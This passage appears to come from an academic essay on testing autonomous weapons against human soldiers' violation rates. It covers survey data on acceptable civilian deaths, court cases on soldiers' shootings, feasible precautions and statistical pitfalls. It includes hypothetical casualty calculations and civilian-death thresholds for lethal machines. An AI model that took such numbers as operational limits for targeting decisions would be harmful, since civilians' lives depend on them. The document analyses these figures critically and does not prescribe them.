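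Participants first said whether each place was a legitimate target, leaving civilian casualties aside. For the headquarters, 97 per cent of officers, 91 per cent of academics and 74 per cent of laypeople said yes, and the figures for the air base were a little lower. Those who said yes could then permit the attack only if it put no civilian lives at risk, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

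Laypeople split fairly evenly between the two extremes and naming a number. Academics and officers chose the extremes less often, as people who understand the rule should, since proportionality neither forbids all civilian deaths nor permits unlimited ones. The table gives the answers of those who named a number. The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half | Answers |
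|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 66 | 50 | 15 to 100 | 69 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 | 99 |
| Laypeople | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 196 | 40 | 12 to 100 | 160 |

Among the middle half of officers, the highest answer for the headquarters was almost seven times the lowest, and among the middle half of academics it was ten times the lowest. The other half of each group gave answers outside these ranges. The officers' mean was 11,448, but a single answer of about a million would account for nearly all of that, so the median is a much better guide to what a typical officer thought.

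To measure agreement, Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median. They proposed 1 as the highest ratio that could count as reasonable agreement. A group with a median of 100 and a middle half from 50 to 150 would just qualify. For the headquarters, the figures in the table give ratios of 3.4 for officers, 3.6 for academics and 1.9 for laypeople. For the air base, the ratios are 1.6, 1.7 and 2.2. Laypeople therefore agreed with one another more closely than the experts did on the headquarters, but the ratio overstates their agreement because so many of them chose an extreme and never named a number.

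Splitting the experts by nationality did not bring any group's ratio down to 1. The lowest ratio, 1.15, came from academics outside the United States judging the headquarters, and the highest, 5.43, came from American officers judging the same target. The middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. Americans in both professions also tended to accept more deaths. The Israel Democracy Institute's article *Study Reveals* calls the Israeli officers' lower tolerance of civilian casualties the experiment's most interesting finding.

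The researchers suggest that the American answers spread more widely because people are less sensitive to differences between large numbers than between small ones, so those who think in hundreds will vary more than those who think in tens. This probably explains part of the spread. But if the spread grew only in proportion to the size of the numbers, dividing it by the median would cancel the effect, and the American officers' ratio of spread to median is still far higher than the best group's.

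The results support only some of the committee's predictions from 2000. National background made a large difference, as the committee expected. Combat experience made no real difference to officers' answers, and neither did academics' field (law, philosophy or political science). Academics and officers did differ over the headquarters, but the academics accepted more deaths. The academics were not human rights lawyers, who might have answered differently.

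Academics and officers responded to the importance of the target, accepting more deaths on average for the headquarters than for the air base. Laypeople did not do so reliably. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon's *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that experts' proportionality judgements respond to relevant facts. Still, the officers' median was 50 deaths for both targets, so a designer who copied it would set the same limit for the enemy's supreme headquarters as for one small air base.

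The researchers also varied details that should not matter. Some participants read an estimate that the attack would kill about 30 civilians, some read about the attack as a past event, and the order of the two targets changed. Statman and colleagues conclude that such details swayed academics and laypeople but not officers. Their evidence is weak, because only two effects were significant even at the 10 per cent level. Academics accepted more deaths if they read about the headquarters first, and laypeople accepted more if the attack was described as past. The estimate of 30 had no effect at that level in any group. That result gives little support to Dorsey's worry about anchoring, although a forecast in a questionnaire carries less authority than an official limit or a computer's recommendation.

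A larger weakness of the experiment is that most of the academics never named a number. Only 82 of the 289 did so for either target, compared with 123 of the 234 officers. The measure of agreement leaves out those who declined, who may have thought the question had no numerical answer. The officers also answered alone, whereas a commander planning a strike on a headquarters would normally have a staff, a legal adviser and standing orders. Discussion would be more likely to narrow the spread of answers within one army than the gap between two armies.

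### An attack expected to kill 100

Suppose an autonomous weapon can strike the headquarters in the scenario and calculates that the strike would kill 100 civilians. Its designer wants it to act as a reasonable commander would, and has only these answers as a guide.

The machine attacks if its designer copies the median academic, whose limit is 125 deaths, but not if the designer copies the median officer, whose limit is 50. The ratio and the width of the middle half imply that the median American officer would accept about 175 deaths, so a machine built on American answers also attacks. A machine built on Israeli answers does not, because the Israeli median cannot have been above 50 if the median for all the officers was 50. For the air base, every group in the table has a median below 100, but at least a quarter of each group would have accepted 100 deaths.

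Averaging the groups would produce a number, but nobody would have a reason to treat it as the law. The designer would have to choose how many Americans and Israelis to include, and that choice alone could determine whether the machine fires.

A tester would have similar trouble scoring the result. Of the officers who named a figure for the headquarters, at least half would refuse an attack expected to kill 100 people and at least a quarter would permit it. If the tester counts a violation whenever most officers would refuse, the machine violates the law by attacking, and so does every officer who would permit the attack. If the tester counts only attacks that nearly all officers would refuse, neither the machine nor those officers violate the law. The second method is closer to how the committee expected reasonable commanders to judge, because it leaves room for disagreement in close cases.

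But it also allows a machine to pass while killing far more people than human commanders would. Suppose there are 100 opportunities to strike a headquarters, each strike is expected to kill 150 civilians, and 30% of officers would approve such a strike. If a different officer decides each case, about 30 strikes go ahead and about 4,500 civilians die. A machine with a limit of 200 civilian deaths per strike, the upper end of the middle half of officers' limits, approves all 100 strikes and kills about 15,000. The tester records no violations for the officers or the machine, because a substantial minority of officers would have approved each strike.

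In the Kupreškić case, decided in January 2000, ICTY judges suggested that a series of attacks in the grey area between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful might, taken together, break the law. The committee advising the ICTY prosecutor interpreted this narrowly and held that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by accumulating. On the committee's view, the machine with a limit of 200 has committed no violations. To detect such a machine, a tester would have to count clear violations and also compare how often the machine and the officers approve attacks in the grey area.

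A cautious designer could instead set the limit low enough that most officers would accept every attack the machine makes. For the headquarters, at least three-quarters of the officers who named a figure would permit an attack expected to kill 30 people. In their closing comment on the experiment, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that a state with a human army might similarly hold back in doubtful cases when its existence is not under threat, and otherwise follow its best judgement. They recognise that holding back has a moral drawback, because it can help an aggressor and leave the state's own civilians exposed to attack. A machine built this way would probably commit few clear violations, but it would refuse attacks that many reasonable commanders would make.

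### Replies to the experiment

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman point out that experts agree about extreme cases, and suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only those in mind when they wrote "excessive". They do not conclude that lawyers should abandon the rule. The figures largely support the claim that experts agree about extreme cases. At least three-quarters of the officers who named a number would permit an attack on the headquarters that was expected to kill 10 people, and at least three-quarters would forbid one expected to kill 1,000. If the rule covers only such cases, a designer could probably build a machine that obeys it. But Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman also think that most attacks fall between the extremes, and that courts should therefore rarely convict people of disproportionate attacks. A machine's good record would then show only that it avoids clearly excessive attacks.

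Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor who replied to the experiment in the same Hebrew report, thinks it looked for the wrong thing. In his view, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. A commander must collect the information a reasonable commander would collect, plan to reduce harm, and warn civilians unless a warning would defeat the operation. The best-informed person available should make the decision, and the army must investigate afterwards if civilians die. He says that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, and that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions.

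Cohen's view would suit a designer much better than a disputed number, because a tester can check whether a machine gathered the required information or issued a warning. But it does not settle the case in the experiment. The participants knew that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, and an army that has taken every precaution still has to decide whether to kill the people who remain. Precautions are also a separate duty in the treaty. If proportionality required only care, attackers who planned carefully and gave warnings would satisfy it even if they killed a thousand civilians to destroy one truck.

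Mordechai Kremnitzer, another Israeli law professor who replied, attributes the disagreement to three causes: the rule is vague, people have conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians as a side effect, and participants may have had different ideas of what the attack would achieve. Participants were told that destroying the headquarters would have considerable strategic value, but not how long the enemy would take to recover or how many lives the attack might save. An officer who imagined the invasion collapsing could have named a very different number from one who imagined a deputy taking over by the evening, even if both valued civilian lives in the same way.

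This is the best of the replies, because it means the spread of answers mixes two kinds of disagreement. Better intelligence could bring officers closer together on what an attack will achieve, but not on how many deaths a given gain is worth. Statman and colleagues could have separated the two by telling everyone, for example, that the attack would save 300 lives. But commanders in real wars don't have that information either, so the experiment may still fairly show how far their decisions would diverge.

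Kremnitzer proposes several ways to narrow the disagreement. Planners should express the military advantage in lives saved wherever they can, so that they are comparing lives with lives. They should also ask how many of their own civilians they would accept an enemy killing for a similar advantage. He would tighten the rule so that the realistic advantage must significantly outweigh the harm. He would also have experienced commanders, prosecutors, defenders and judges hold mock trials, because real courts have produced too few decisions to provide guidance.

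Counting lives saved would help a designer most, since a machine could then compare two quantities of the same kind. But the decision would then depend on a forecast of lives saved, which an army eager to attack can easily exaggerate. The army can at least check its forecasts against later events over many attacks, whereas it has no comparable way to check a commander's sense of what a headquarters is worth.

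A later philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), is more pessimistic. It argues that disagreement on this scale casts serious doubt on whether experts can give armies any practical guidance, and proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. An army could use this idea to choose and train officers, but it is hard to see how a tester could use it to compare a commander with a machine. If good character shows in decisions, the tester would still have to judge those decisions.

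### Judging an attack by its outcome

Even if reviewers agreed on a limit, they would have to apply it without hindsight, and they usually know how an attack ended by the time they review it. Suppose two commanders receive identical intelligence and each fires one shell at a lookout post. In one village the street is empty, but in the other a wedding party comes round the corner after the shell has left the gun. The two decisions were equally good or bad, but a reviewer who has seen photographs of the wedding may find it hard to treat them alike.

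Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether knowing the outcome of a military decision, especially harm to civilians, biased how people judged it. They gave short descriptions of military decisions to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. Knowing the outcome generally did change participants' judgments. Expertise reduced the effect somewhat, and people who had made operational decisions themselves may have been less prone to it than the legal experts.

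Outcome bias could distort the Arkin test even if reviewers were equally prone to it when judging humans and machines. Armies tend to investigate soldiers after civilians have died, so reviewers of human conduct will often know about a bad outcome. If the machine's record comes mainly from simulations in which nobody dies, reviewers may judge its decisions more leniently. The human violation rate would look too high, and the machine would have an easier standard to meet. Testers could reduce the problem by giving reviewers only the information available before each attack and not telling them whether a human or a machine made the decision. Broude and Levy's findings support putting experienced officers on the review panel, but those officers may still disagree widely about how many deaths are too many.

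## What counts as similar circumstances

After choosing the human whose conduct sets the standard, a force has to decide what that person and the machine must have in common. Three of Lucas's four wordings of the test require "similar circumstances", but none defines the phrase. A tester could keep as many as six things the same: the physical scene, the information, the time to decide, the danger to whoever decides, the orders, and the available options. A machine that replaces a soldier at a post may share only the scene and the orders with that soldier.

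### Two shootings in Belfast

Courts that try soldiers for killings must decide which of these circumstances count. Two cases from Northern Ireland are useful here, although they fell under criminal and human rights law rather than the law of armed conflict.

In September 1990 a stolen car accelerated towards an army patrol in West Belfast with its headlights full on, and the soldiers opened fire. Magrath (1995), in *Shooting of joyrider by soldier was murder*, reports that the trial judge accepted that Private Lee Clegg fired his first three shots in defence of himself or another soldier. The judge found that Clegg fired his fourth after the car had passed, when the danger was over, and that it hit a passenger in the back. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for murder. According to the University of Exeter's *Lee Clegg*, another court later quashed the conviction because new evidence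 suggested that the fourth bullet had entered the side of the car, and a retrial cleared him of murder. Although the evidence changed, both courts considered where the car was when Clegg fired.

A speaker in a parliamentary debate on the case drew an even finer distinction (Hansard, 1995). A soldier who shoots a man about to throw a bomb is within the rules of engagement, but one who shoots just after the man has thrown it could be committing a serious crime.

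The other case depended on what the soldiers knew and what options they had. In 1985 a 17-year-old driving a stolen car rammed his way through an army checkpoint in Belfast, and soldiers who believed that the people in the car were terrorists shot him dead. In *Kelly v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the European Commission of Human Rights accepted a Belfast judge's finding that this belief was reasonable, because the soldiers knew that the car was stolen and had seen how violently the driver tried to escape. The soldiers had a caltrop, a spiked device for stopping cars, in the back of their Land Rover, but they had no time to lay it across the road, so they could only shoot or let the car go.

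Judges in an earlier Northern Irish case had already raised both of these issues. Lord Justice McGonigal asked whether less violent means could have prevented the harm the soldier feared (quoted in the case-law collection of IHRDA, a human rights institute). When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Diplock said in *Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference no 1 of 1975* that a court must judge the soldier by the "brief second or two" he had to decide and the stress he was under.

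A commentator in The Independent complained that Clegg's patrol had gone out to catch joyriders, but that nobody had told the soldiers, who thought they were looking for the IRA as usual. Nobody raised this at the trial. A tester who gave a machine the full briefing and then compared its conduct with that patrol's would be crediting the machine for the better briefing.

### One car, three readings

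"Similar circumstances" can mean at least three things. On the *same-scene* reading, the soldier and the machine face the same event in the same place under the same orders, each with whatever senses, time and equipment it has. On the *same-information* reading, the tester asks what a person would have done knowing everything the machine knew. The *same-options-and-risks* reading also gives that person the machine's time, its alternatives to firing and its freedom from danger.

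Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at 72 kilometres an hour and does not stop when signalled. It is 60 metres away, so it will arrive in three seconds. The driver is a father taking his daughter to hospital, and his brakes have failed.

| Circumstance | Soldier at the checkpoint | Machine at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | a straight road at dusk | the same |
| Information | headlights and a shape behind the windscreen | also a heat image of a small child on the back seat |
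| Time | three seconds | three seconds, or longer if it lets the car hit it |
| Danger | may die | only equipment at risk |
| Orders | fire only to protect life | the same |
| Options | fire or do nothing | fire, raise a barrier, or take the impact |

A soldier who fires and kills the father has made a terrible mistake, but a court may well decide that he reasonably feared a car bomb. If the machine fires instead, the tester records no violation under the same-scene reading, because a soldier might lawfully have done the same there.

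On the same-information reading, the tester asks whether a soldier who had seen the child would have fired. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, propose this as a rule of thumb for handling doubt, asking whether a reasonable attacker with all the data the machine had would attack. Some soldiers might still fire, since a bomber could bring a child along, but many would not. On the same-options-and-risks reading, the machine almost certainly fails, because a human who was somewhere safe and could raise a barrier would have no reason to shoot anyone.

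Schmitt and Thurnher's account of doubt gives a reason to move from the second reading towards the third. They say that an attacker deciding how much doubt to accept may consider the danger to his own force, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity later. If nobody is in danger, one of the main reasons for shooting despite doubt disappears. Building on Arkin's point about self-preservation, they add that a machine could even let an enemy destroy it to learn who the enemy was.

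The machine can safely wait only if there are no people at or near the post. If thirty soldiers are asleep behind it, or families are queuing in their cars beside it, a bomb would kill them whoever was on guard. Waiting is then about as dangerous for a machine as for a soldier, and the readings of "similar circumstances" differ less.

The result depends heavily on which circumstances count as similar, as an invented example shows. Over a year, 100 civilian cars fail to stop at checkpoints guarded by soldiers, who fire on 30 of them. Reviewers excuse 24 of these shootings as reasonable mistakes and find 6 unlawful. At similar checkpoints, machines face another 100 such cars and fire on 10. If the reviewers judge the machines as they would soldiers in the same place, they find 2 of the 10 shootings unlawful. If they take the heat images into account, they find 7 unlawful, and if they also consider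 that the machines could have waited safely, they find all 10 unlawful. The human figure changes too, because soldiers with better images and less to fear would commit fewer unlawful shootings.

| Reading | Soldiers' unlawful shootings | Machines' unlawful shootings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene | 6 | 2 | passes |
| Same information | 3 | 7 | fails |
| Same options and risks | 1 | 10 | fails |

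The machines fired on a third as many civilian cars as the soldiers did, yet they fail the test under two of the three readings. A force that used either of those readings to decide what to deploy would keep the soldiers, and more civilians would come under fire. In the soldiers' column, only the 6 comes from a record of what soldiers did, while the 3 and the 1 are guesses about how soldiers would behave at a checkpoint none of them has ever guarded.

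### Limits and abilities

A tester therefore faces a dilemma. If the tester keeps the human's limits fixed, the machine is excused for limits it does not have. In the example, reviewers on the same-scene reading forgive eight shootings because a frightened soldier with a poor view might have done the same, although the machine was not frightened and had a good view. But if the tester gives the human the machine's abilities, the machine is compared with a person who has heat vision and no fear of dying, whom nobody has observed. The research Heller collected on tired and frightened soldiers provides little evidence of how such a person would act.

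Schwarz and Renic object that people wrote the law for other people, which is a good reason not to extend the soldier's excuses to a machine. Lord Diplock's allowance for having only a second or two to decide is a good example, though it comes from criminal law. He made it for a man under stress, and it would be odd to make it for a device that feels no stress.

The other half of the dilemma is less serious than it looks. A soldier in a bunker can watch the same heat image that an unmanned gun at the checkpoint uses, can raise the same barrier, and will not die if the car explodes. Forces already fly armed aircraft by remote control, so testers can study people who kill from safety with good sensors. Schmitt and Thurnher mention scholars who think that an autonomous weapon's sensors must at least be "comparable" to those of manned or remotely piloted aircraft. The operator's decisions could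 serve as a benchmark in the same way. Some differences would remain, because the operator gets tired, cannot watch twenty cameras at once and may receive the picture late. But a remote operator of the same hardware is probably the best human comparator for a machine at a checkpoint, and far better than an imaginary soldier.

The same-information reading is stricter than the same-scene reading when the machine has better information than a soldier, but more lenient when the machine has worse information. Suppose the machine at the checkpoint has only a crude radar, which shows a large object approaching fast. If it fires, it passes, because a person who saw only the radar screen might well fire too. A soldier on the road might have seen the father waving through the window. A tester can avoid this leniency by applying both readings and requiring the machine to do at least as well as both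 a person at the scene and a person who has its data.

### Feasible precautions

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker's obligations already depend on what the attacker knows. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, traces this to the "Rendulic Rule", named after a German general tried after the Second World War. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench with the crew of an aircraft firing on it. The infantryman can hear a wounded man screaming and see that he has dropped his weapon, so he must not shoot. The crew cannot tell, and the law does not require them to. Wood applies the same approach to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting determine what they can recognise.

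The duty to take precautions works in a similar way. Attackers must do what is "feasible", which states have defined as what is practicable in all the circumstances, both military and humanitarian. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, stresses that better technology does not give an army additional legal duties, but also quotes with approval the view that "feasibility depends on the available technology". These claims are compatible because the same duty can require more of an army with better equipment. Two armies may both have to check that a building is a barracks before attacking it. If one has a spare drone and can watch the building for a day, it has to do more to meet that duty than one that has a man with binoculars. If it urgently needs the drone elsewhere, watching for a day may stop being feasible.

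This counts against using the same-scene reading alone. If a machine can wait for a better look without putting anyone at risk, waiting is very likely a feasible precaution, and attacking without waiting may be unlawful even if a soldier in the same place could lawfully have fired. The machine would then match human conduct and still break the law. The precautions required of a machine also grow as its sensors improve, while a benchmark taken from soldiers' behaviour stays fixed until someone measures the soldiers again.

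Tying duties to capability could tempt a developer to leave capability out. Blank notes that the law does not require states to buy advanced equipment, so a force could order a machine without a heat camera and could not be held responsible for ignoring a heat image. Once it owned the camera, the force would have less freedom to go without it. Schmitt and Thurnher say it would clearly be unlawful to switch off the sensors a weapon needs to tell military from civilian aircraft and then send it where civilian aircraft might be present. The same-scene comparison gives some protection against the machine without the camera, since a soldier with ordinary eyesight may outperform it.

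Commanders must also choose the available means likely to do the least harm to civilians without giving up military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher regard this rule as the key to the controversy. On their reading, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon that would probably harm more civilians than a human-controlled one, if the human-controlled weapon is as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. The rule already requires comparing humans with machines, but only for a single attack and the weapons on hand. An army that has a remotely operated gun must consider using it, no matter how badly its infantry would have done.

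The result can depend on what options the attacker has, as an example from Wood shows. An enemy headquarters in a city has between five and ten civilian staff, and the attacker has only a precision bomb and an autonomous drone armed with a gun. The bomb would kill everyone inside. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so it would probably kill between three and five of the civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker may not choose the bomb, which is persuasive if those are the only two options. But if the attacker could also send soldiers who would not make these mistakes, the drone might be the wrong choice. The bomber crew and the soldiers are both "human agents" attacking the same building, so whether the drone passes could depend on which of them it is compared with.

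Wood also argues that the drone's mistakes would not breach distinction, because the attacker aims the drone at the headquarters and expects the deaths as a side effect, as with the bomb. Wood calls a core contention of the article controversial, and a tester could reasonably disagree with this argument. A tester who counted each cleaner the drone picks out and shoots as a separate violation would find up to five, where Wood finds none.

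### Which traits the reasonable person shares

English criminal law had a similar dispute about people. For decades a defendant could reduce murder to manslaughter by showing that the victim had provoked him and that a reasonable man might have reacted as he did. Courts had to decide how much the reasonable man resembled the defendant. In *Bedder* (1954), an impotent man had killed a woman who taunted him about his impotence, and the House of Lords told juries to imagine a reasonable man who was not impotent, which made the taunt almost meaningless. In *Camplin* (1978), which concerned a boy of 15, Lord Diplock gave the reasonable person the defendant's age and sex, and any other characteristic that affected how serious the provocation was to him.

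The judges disagreed about characteristics that make a person worse at controlling himself. In 2000 a narrow majority of the House of Lords let a jury consider a defendant's depression when judging his self-control. In 2005 the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some other jurisdictions, refused to follow that decision, and Parliament later replaced the defence with one that assumes a normal degree of tolerance and self-restraint. The law therefore considers traits that change the situation a person faces, but mostly disregards traits that make him less able to meet the standard.

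The same division would help a tester, who should count the danger of death as part of a soldier's situation, but not a tendency to panic. The tester should also count a machine's armour and the absence of anyone inside it, which make a hasty shot harder to excuse. A vision system that mistakes crutches for rifles makes the machine less able to comply, and the tester should not excuse it by imagining a reasonable soldier with equally bad eyesight.

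Sensors belong partly on both sides, because a camera determines both what information the machine has and how well it can comply. But the camera is a choice developers make, unlike a 15-year-old's age, so there is good reason to treat a poor camera as a defect in the machine unless nothing better was practicable.

### Engagements too fast for people

Some engagements leave no time for a human decision. The Phalanx gun on many warships can fire by itself at incoming missiles whose speed and altitude fall within preset limits. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the pace of combat to increase until human operators cannot keep up.

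The Arkin test has trouble when people cannot do the task, because V(*h*, C) then depends on what they do instead. Suppose forty drones approach a ship and will arrive in ten seconds, and one of them belongs to a television crew. A sailor who examines each drone properly may deal with three before the rest hit the ship. He has broken no rule, so the machine can match him only by breaking none. Another sailor fires at everything in the sky. With him as the benchmark, the machine passes even if it makes no attempt to spare the television crew's drone.

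Testers could instead replay the attack slowly and give officers a minute to judge each drone from the machine's data. This would usefully show whether a careful person could defend the machine's choices. But an officer with forty minutes is doing a different task from anyone on the ship, so the result is a standard for judging the machine's reasoning and can't show how well people perform in such an attack.

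Another solution is to compare decisions that people have time to make. Someone decides to switch the gun on, sets its limits and chooses how long to leave it running. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, expect human commanders to go on making such judgements, including whether civilians are likely to be nearby. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the decision becomes harder to defend the longer ago a person last set the system, because civilians change their habits. An officer who switched the gun on at dawn, when the sea was empty, may have acted reasonably, but the same settings may be reckless by noon, when the fishing boats are out. A tester can compare that officer's decisions with those of an officer who defended a similar ship by other means.

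### Humans with autonomous weapons and humans without them

Wood would make this comparison the general rule. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he argues that nobody can say how reliable a weapon is without saying where it is and who is using it. Even a rifle may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less often there than in a sandy desert. But a trained marine who keeps clearing the sand out may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory.

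The user matters even more for a complicated machine. Wood holds that a reliable system must at least be predictable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner may know exactly what it will do even if a stranger cannot guess. An engineer may know that a weapon performs badly when snow reflects the light, which a new operator may discover only during an attack. Autonomous weapons also need support staff. Wood says a robotic rifleman would require at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, plus whoever transports it. If one of them makes a mistake, the robot may fail in a way that did not show up in laboratory tests.

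Wood would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, and he rejects comparing a machine's reliability directly with a human's. In the Arkin test, *m* would then stand for a unit equipped with the machine and *h* for a unit without it.

Comparing units is a clear improvement, partly because it captures harm that a test of the machine alone would miss. Wood's example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. If a crew fires it near an airport, it may destroy the airport's radar while working as designed. A test of the missile would find no fault, and Wood blames the crew. A comparison of units would count the attack regardless of who was to blame.

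Schwarz and Renic, who oppose these weapons, make a similar demand in a passage that Heller quotes. They ask for a comparison with "autonomous violence as it actually manifests" instead of an imagined system. Wood defends many uses of these weapons, but a record of real units using real weapons would meet both demands.

The drawback is that a pass applies only to the unit that earned it. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers run a machine for a month and it commits two violations, compared with five by an ordinary infantry company. We can infer little from this about what will happen when conscripts take over the machine after a week's training. The force would have to test again with the conscripts, and perhaps once more when they moved from forest to desert. A manufacturer could also blame the crew for any bad result, and Wood's argument would make that excuse seem legitimate. The test can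 reduce this problem by counting all the unit's violations without first deciding who was at fault.

Wood's proposal also doesn't settle which of the three readings of "similar circumstances" to use. A unit with machines may have better images, less to fear and more alternatives than a unit without them. The tester still has to decide whether to compare the two units' actual records or to ask what the unit without machines would have done with the same advantages.

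### Which cases go into the comparison

Whether a machine has a lower violation rate than soldiers can depend on which cases are counted. Suppose soldiers commit 10 violations per 1,000 attacks in the desert and 20 in towns, while a machine commits 2 in the desert and 60 in towns. If 90% of attacks are in the desert, the soldiers' overall rate is 11 and the machine's is 7.8, so the machine passes. If half are in towns, the rates are 15 and 31, and it fails. With these invented figures, the machine passes whenever fewer than one attack in six is in a town. People who live in towns would be right to object that they don't benefit from fewer violations in the desert.

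Averages mislead even more when soldiers and machines work in different places. Suppose another machine is worse than soldiers everywhere, with 12 violations per 1,000 attacks in the desert against their 10, and 24 in towns against their 20. If 90% of the machine's attacks are in the desert and 80% of the soldiers' are in towns, the machine's overall rate is 13.2, lower than the soldiers' 18. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Early records of autonomous weapons will probably be misleading in this way, because a sensible commander tries a new machine in easy places first. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing soldiers and machines separately in each kind of place.

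A harder problem is that owning the machine may change which attacks an army makes. Anderson and Waxman describe a case from Libya in 2011, where NATO's manned aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians. NATO asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones. These drones had human operators, but the case shows how new equipment can make a new kind of attack practical. If an autonomous weapon makes attacks that soldiers could not have made, there is no record of soldiers' conduct in such attacks to compare it with.

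An army might raid only 100 houses a year because each raid endangers its soldiers, and commit violations in 5 of them. If machines commit violations in only 2 of every 100 raids, they pass the test. But with no soldiers at risk, the army might then carry out 400 raids a year, and violations would rise from 5 to 8. The additional raids may also rest on weaker intelligence, since the army presumably started with the houses it was surest about. Machines could also reduce harm, if the army sent them into buildings it would previously have bombed.

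There is little evidence on how large such effects are. Blank remarks that a belief in precise weapons can make war seem "palatable" and so help sustain support for it, but gives no figures. A tester can at least report the number of attacks and the total number of violations alongside the rate. These counts would show an increase like the one in the example, but not whether the machine caused it.

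### A narrow domain of use

Many of these difficulties are smaller if a force asks for permission to use a machine only in a narrow, stated domain. Anderson and Waxman, like Heller, would judge a weapon separately for each setting. They suggest that a force could also give a limited machine stricter rules than the law requires, such as never firing if it detects a civilian. Such a machine would not have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, though it would still have to detect civilians reliably enough to follow the rule.

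Stating the domain in which a machine may be used is a good way to avoid misleading averages. If a force may use the machine only against tanks in an uninhabited desert, the machine's and the soldiers' records in towns are irrelevant. The domain also limits how far the army can expand its attacks, if it specifies the kind of target and the quality of intelligence as well as the place. "Within the northern desert" would leave room for four times as many attacks, much more room than "against armoured vehicles that a second source has confirmed within the past hour".

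Testers would have to fix the domain in advance, together with the human figures that Lucas's Precept 10 requires. Otherwise, the developer could draw the boundary after seeing the results, and a machine that failed in 30 villages and succeeded in 5 could win approval for "villages with wide streets and flat roofs" if those 5 happened to have them.

Circumstances can also stop being similar during an attack. Wood notes that a sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour, and civilians can move just as quickly. If families flee a town and camp overnight in the desert where the machine is operating, it is no longer in the domain where it passed the test, even though its location hasn't changed. Either the machine must detect the change or someone must recall it. Recall may be impossible if the enemy is jamming communications, which Blank expects in a war between well-equipped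 armies.

Even in a narrow domain, the tester still has to choose which reading to use, as another of Wood's examples shows. He imagines an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench and is confined to it for a short time. Wood thinks this is arguably acceptable without direct human oversight, because artillery crews may shell a purely military position without making a new judgement about each shell. With no civilians there, the domain is about as simple as ground combat allows. But the trench may contain wounded or surrendering men. An artillery crew several kilometres away cannot see them, but infantry in the trench can, and a drone hovering three metres above probably can too.

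A drone that shoots surrendering men may pass the test if it is compared with the artillery crew, but it fails if it is compared with an infantryman or a remote operator watching through its camera. The law of precautions supports the stricter comparison, because a machine close enough to see raised hands can feasibly hold its fire. The stated domain specified where and when the machine would fight, but the tester still had to decide which human abilities to compare it with.

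An extremely narrow domain contains few human cases, so the samples are small. Few armies will have a record of how their infantry behaved in forty-minute attacks on isolated trenches at night. If the domain is a single planned attack, no earlier case matches it exactly. The commander then has to ask, as Schmitt and Thurnher say the law already requires, which of the available weapons, human-controlled or autonomous, is likely to do the job with the least harm to civilians.

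## Measuring how humans and machines behave

The Arkin test requires an estimate of V(*h*, C), the rate at which humans break the law in the circumstances where the machine will fight. No reliable estimate exists. The best-known evidence is the Army survey from Iraq that Arkin used to support his low opinion of human conduct. The survey was careful, but it did not measure this rate.

### The Army survey

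Between August and October 2006, a US Army team studied the mental health of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. According to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), commanders there also asked the team to look at ethical behaviour for the first time, so that they could improve training. The results appeared in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006).

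In an anonymous survey, the team asked 1,320 soldiers whether they had mistreated civilians in various ways at least once, and how far they agreed with statements such as "I would report a unit member for the mistreatment of a non-combatant". *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the answers and compares two later surveys of a single brigade, taken before and after its soldiers were trained in battlefield ethics.

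| Answer | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 (1,320) | One brigade before training, 2007 (397) | Same brigade after training, 2008 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians in their presence | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36% | 36% | 59% |
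| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| Would report a comrade for violating the rules of engagement | 36% | 37% | 62% |

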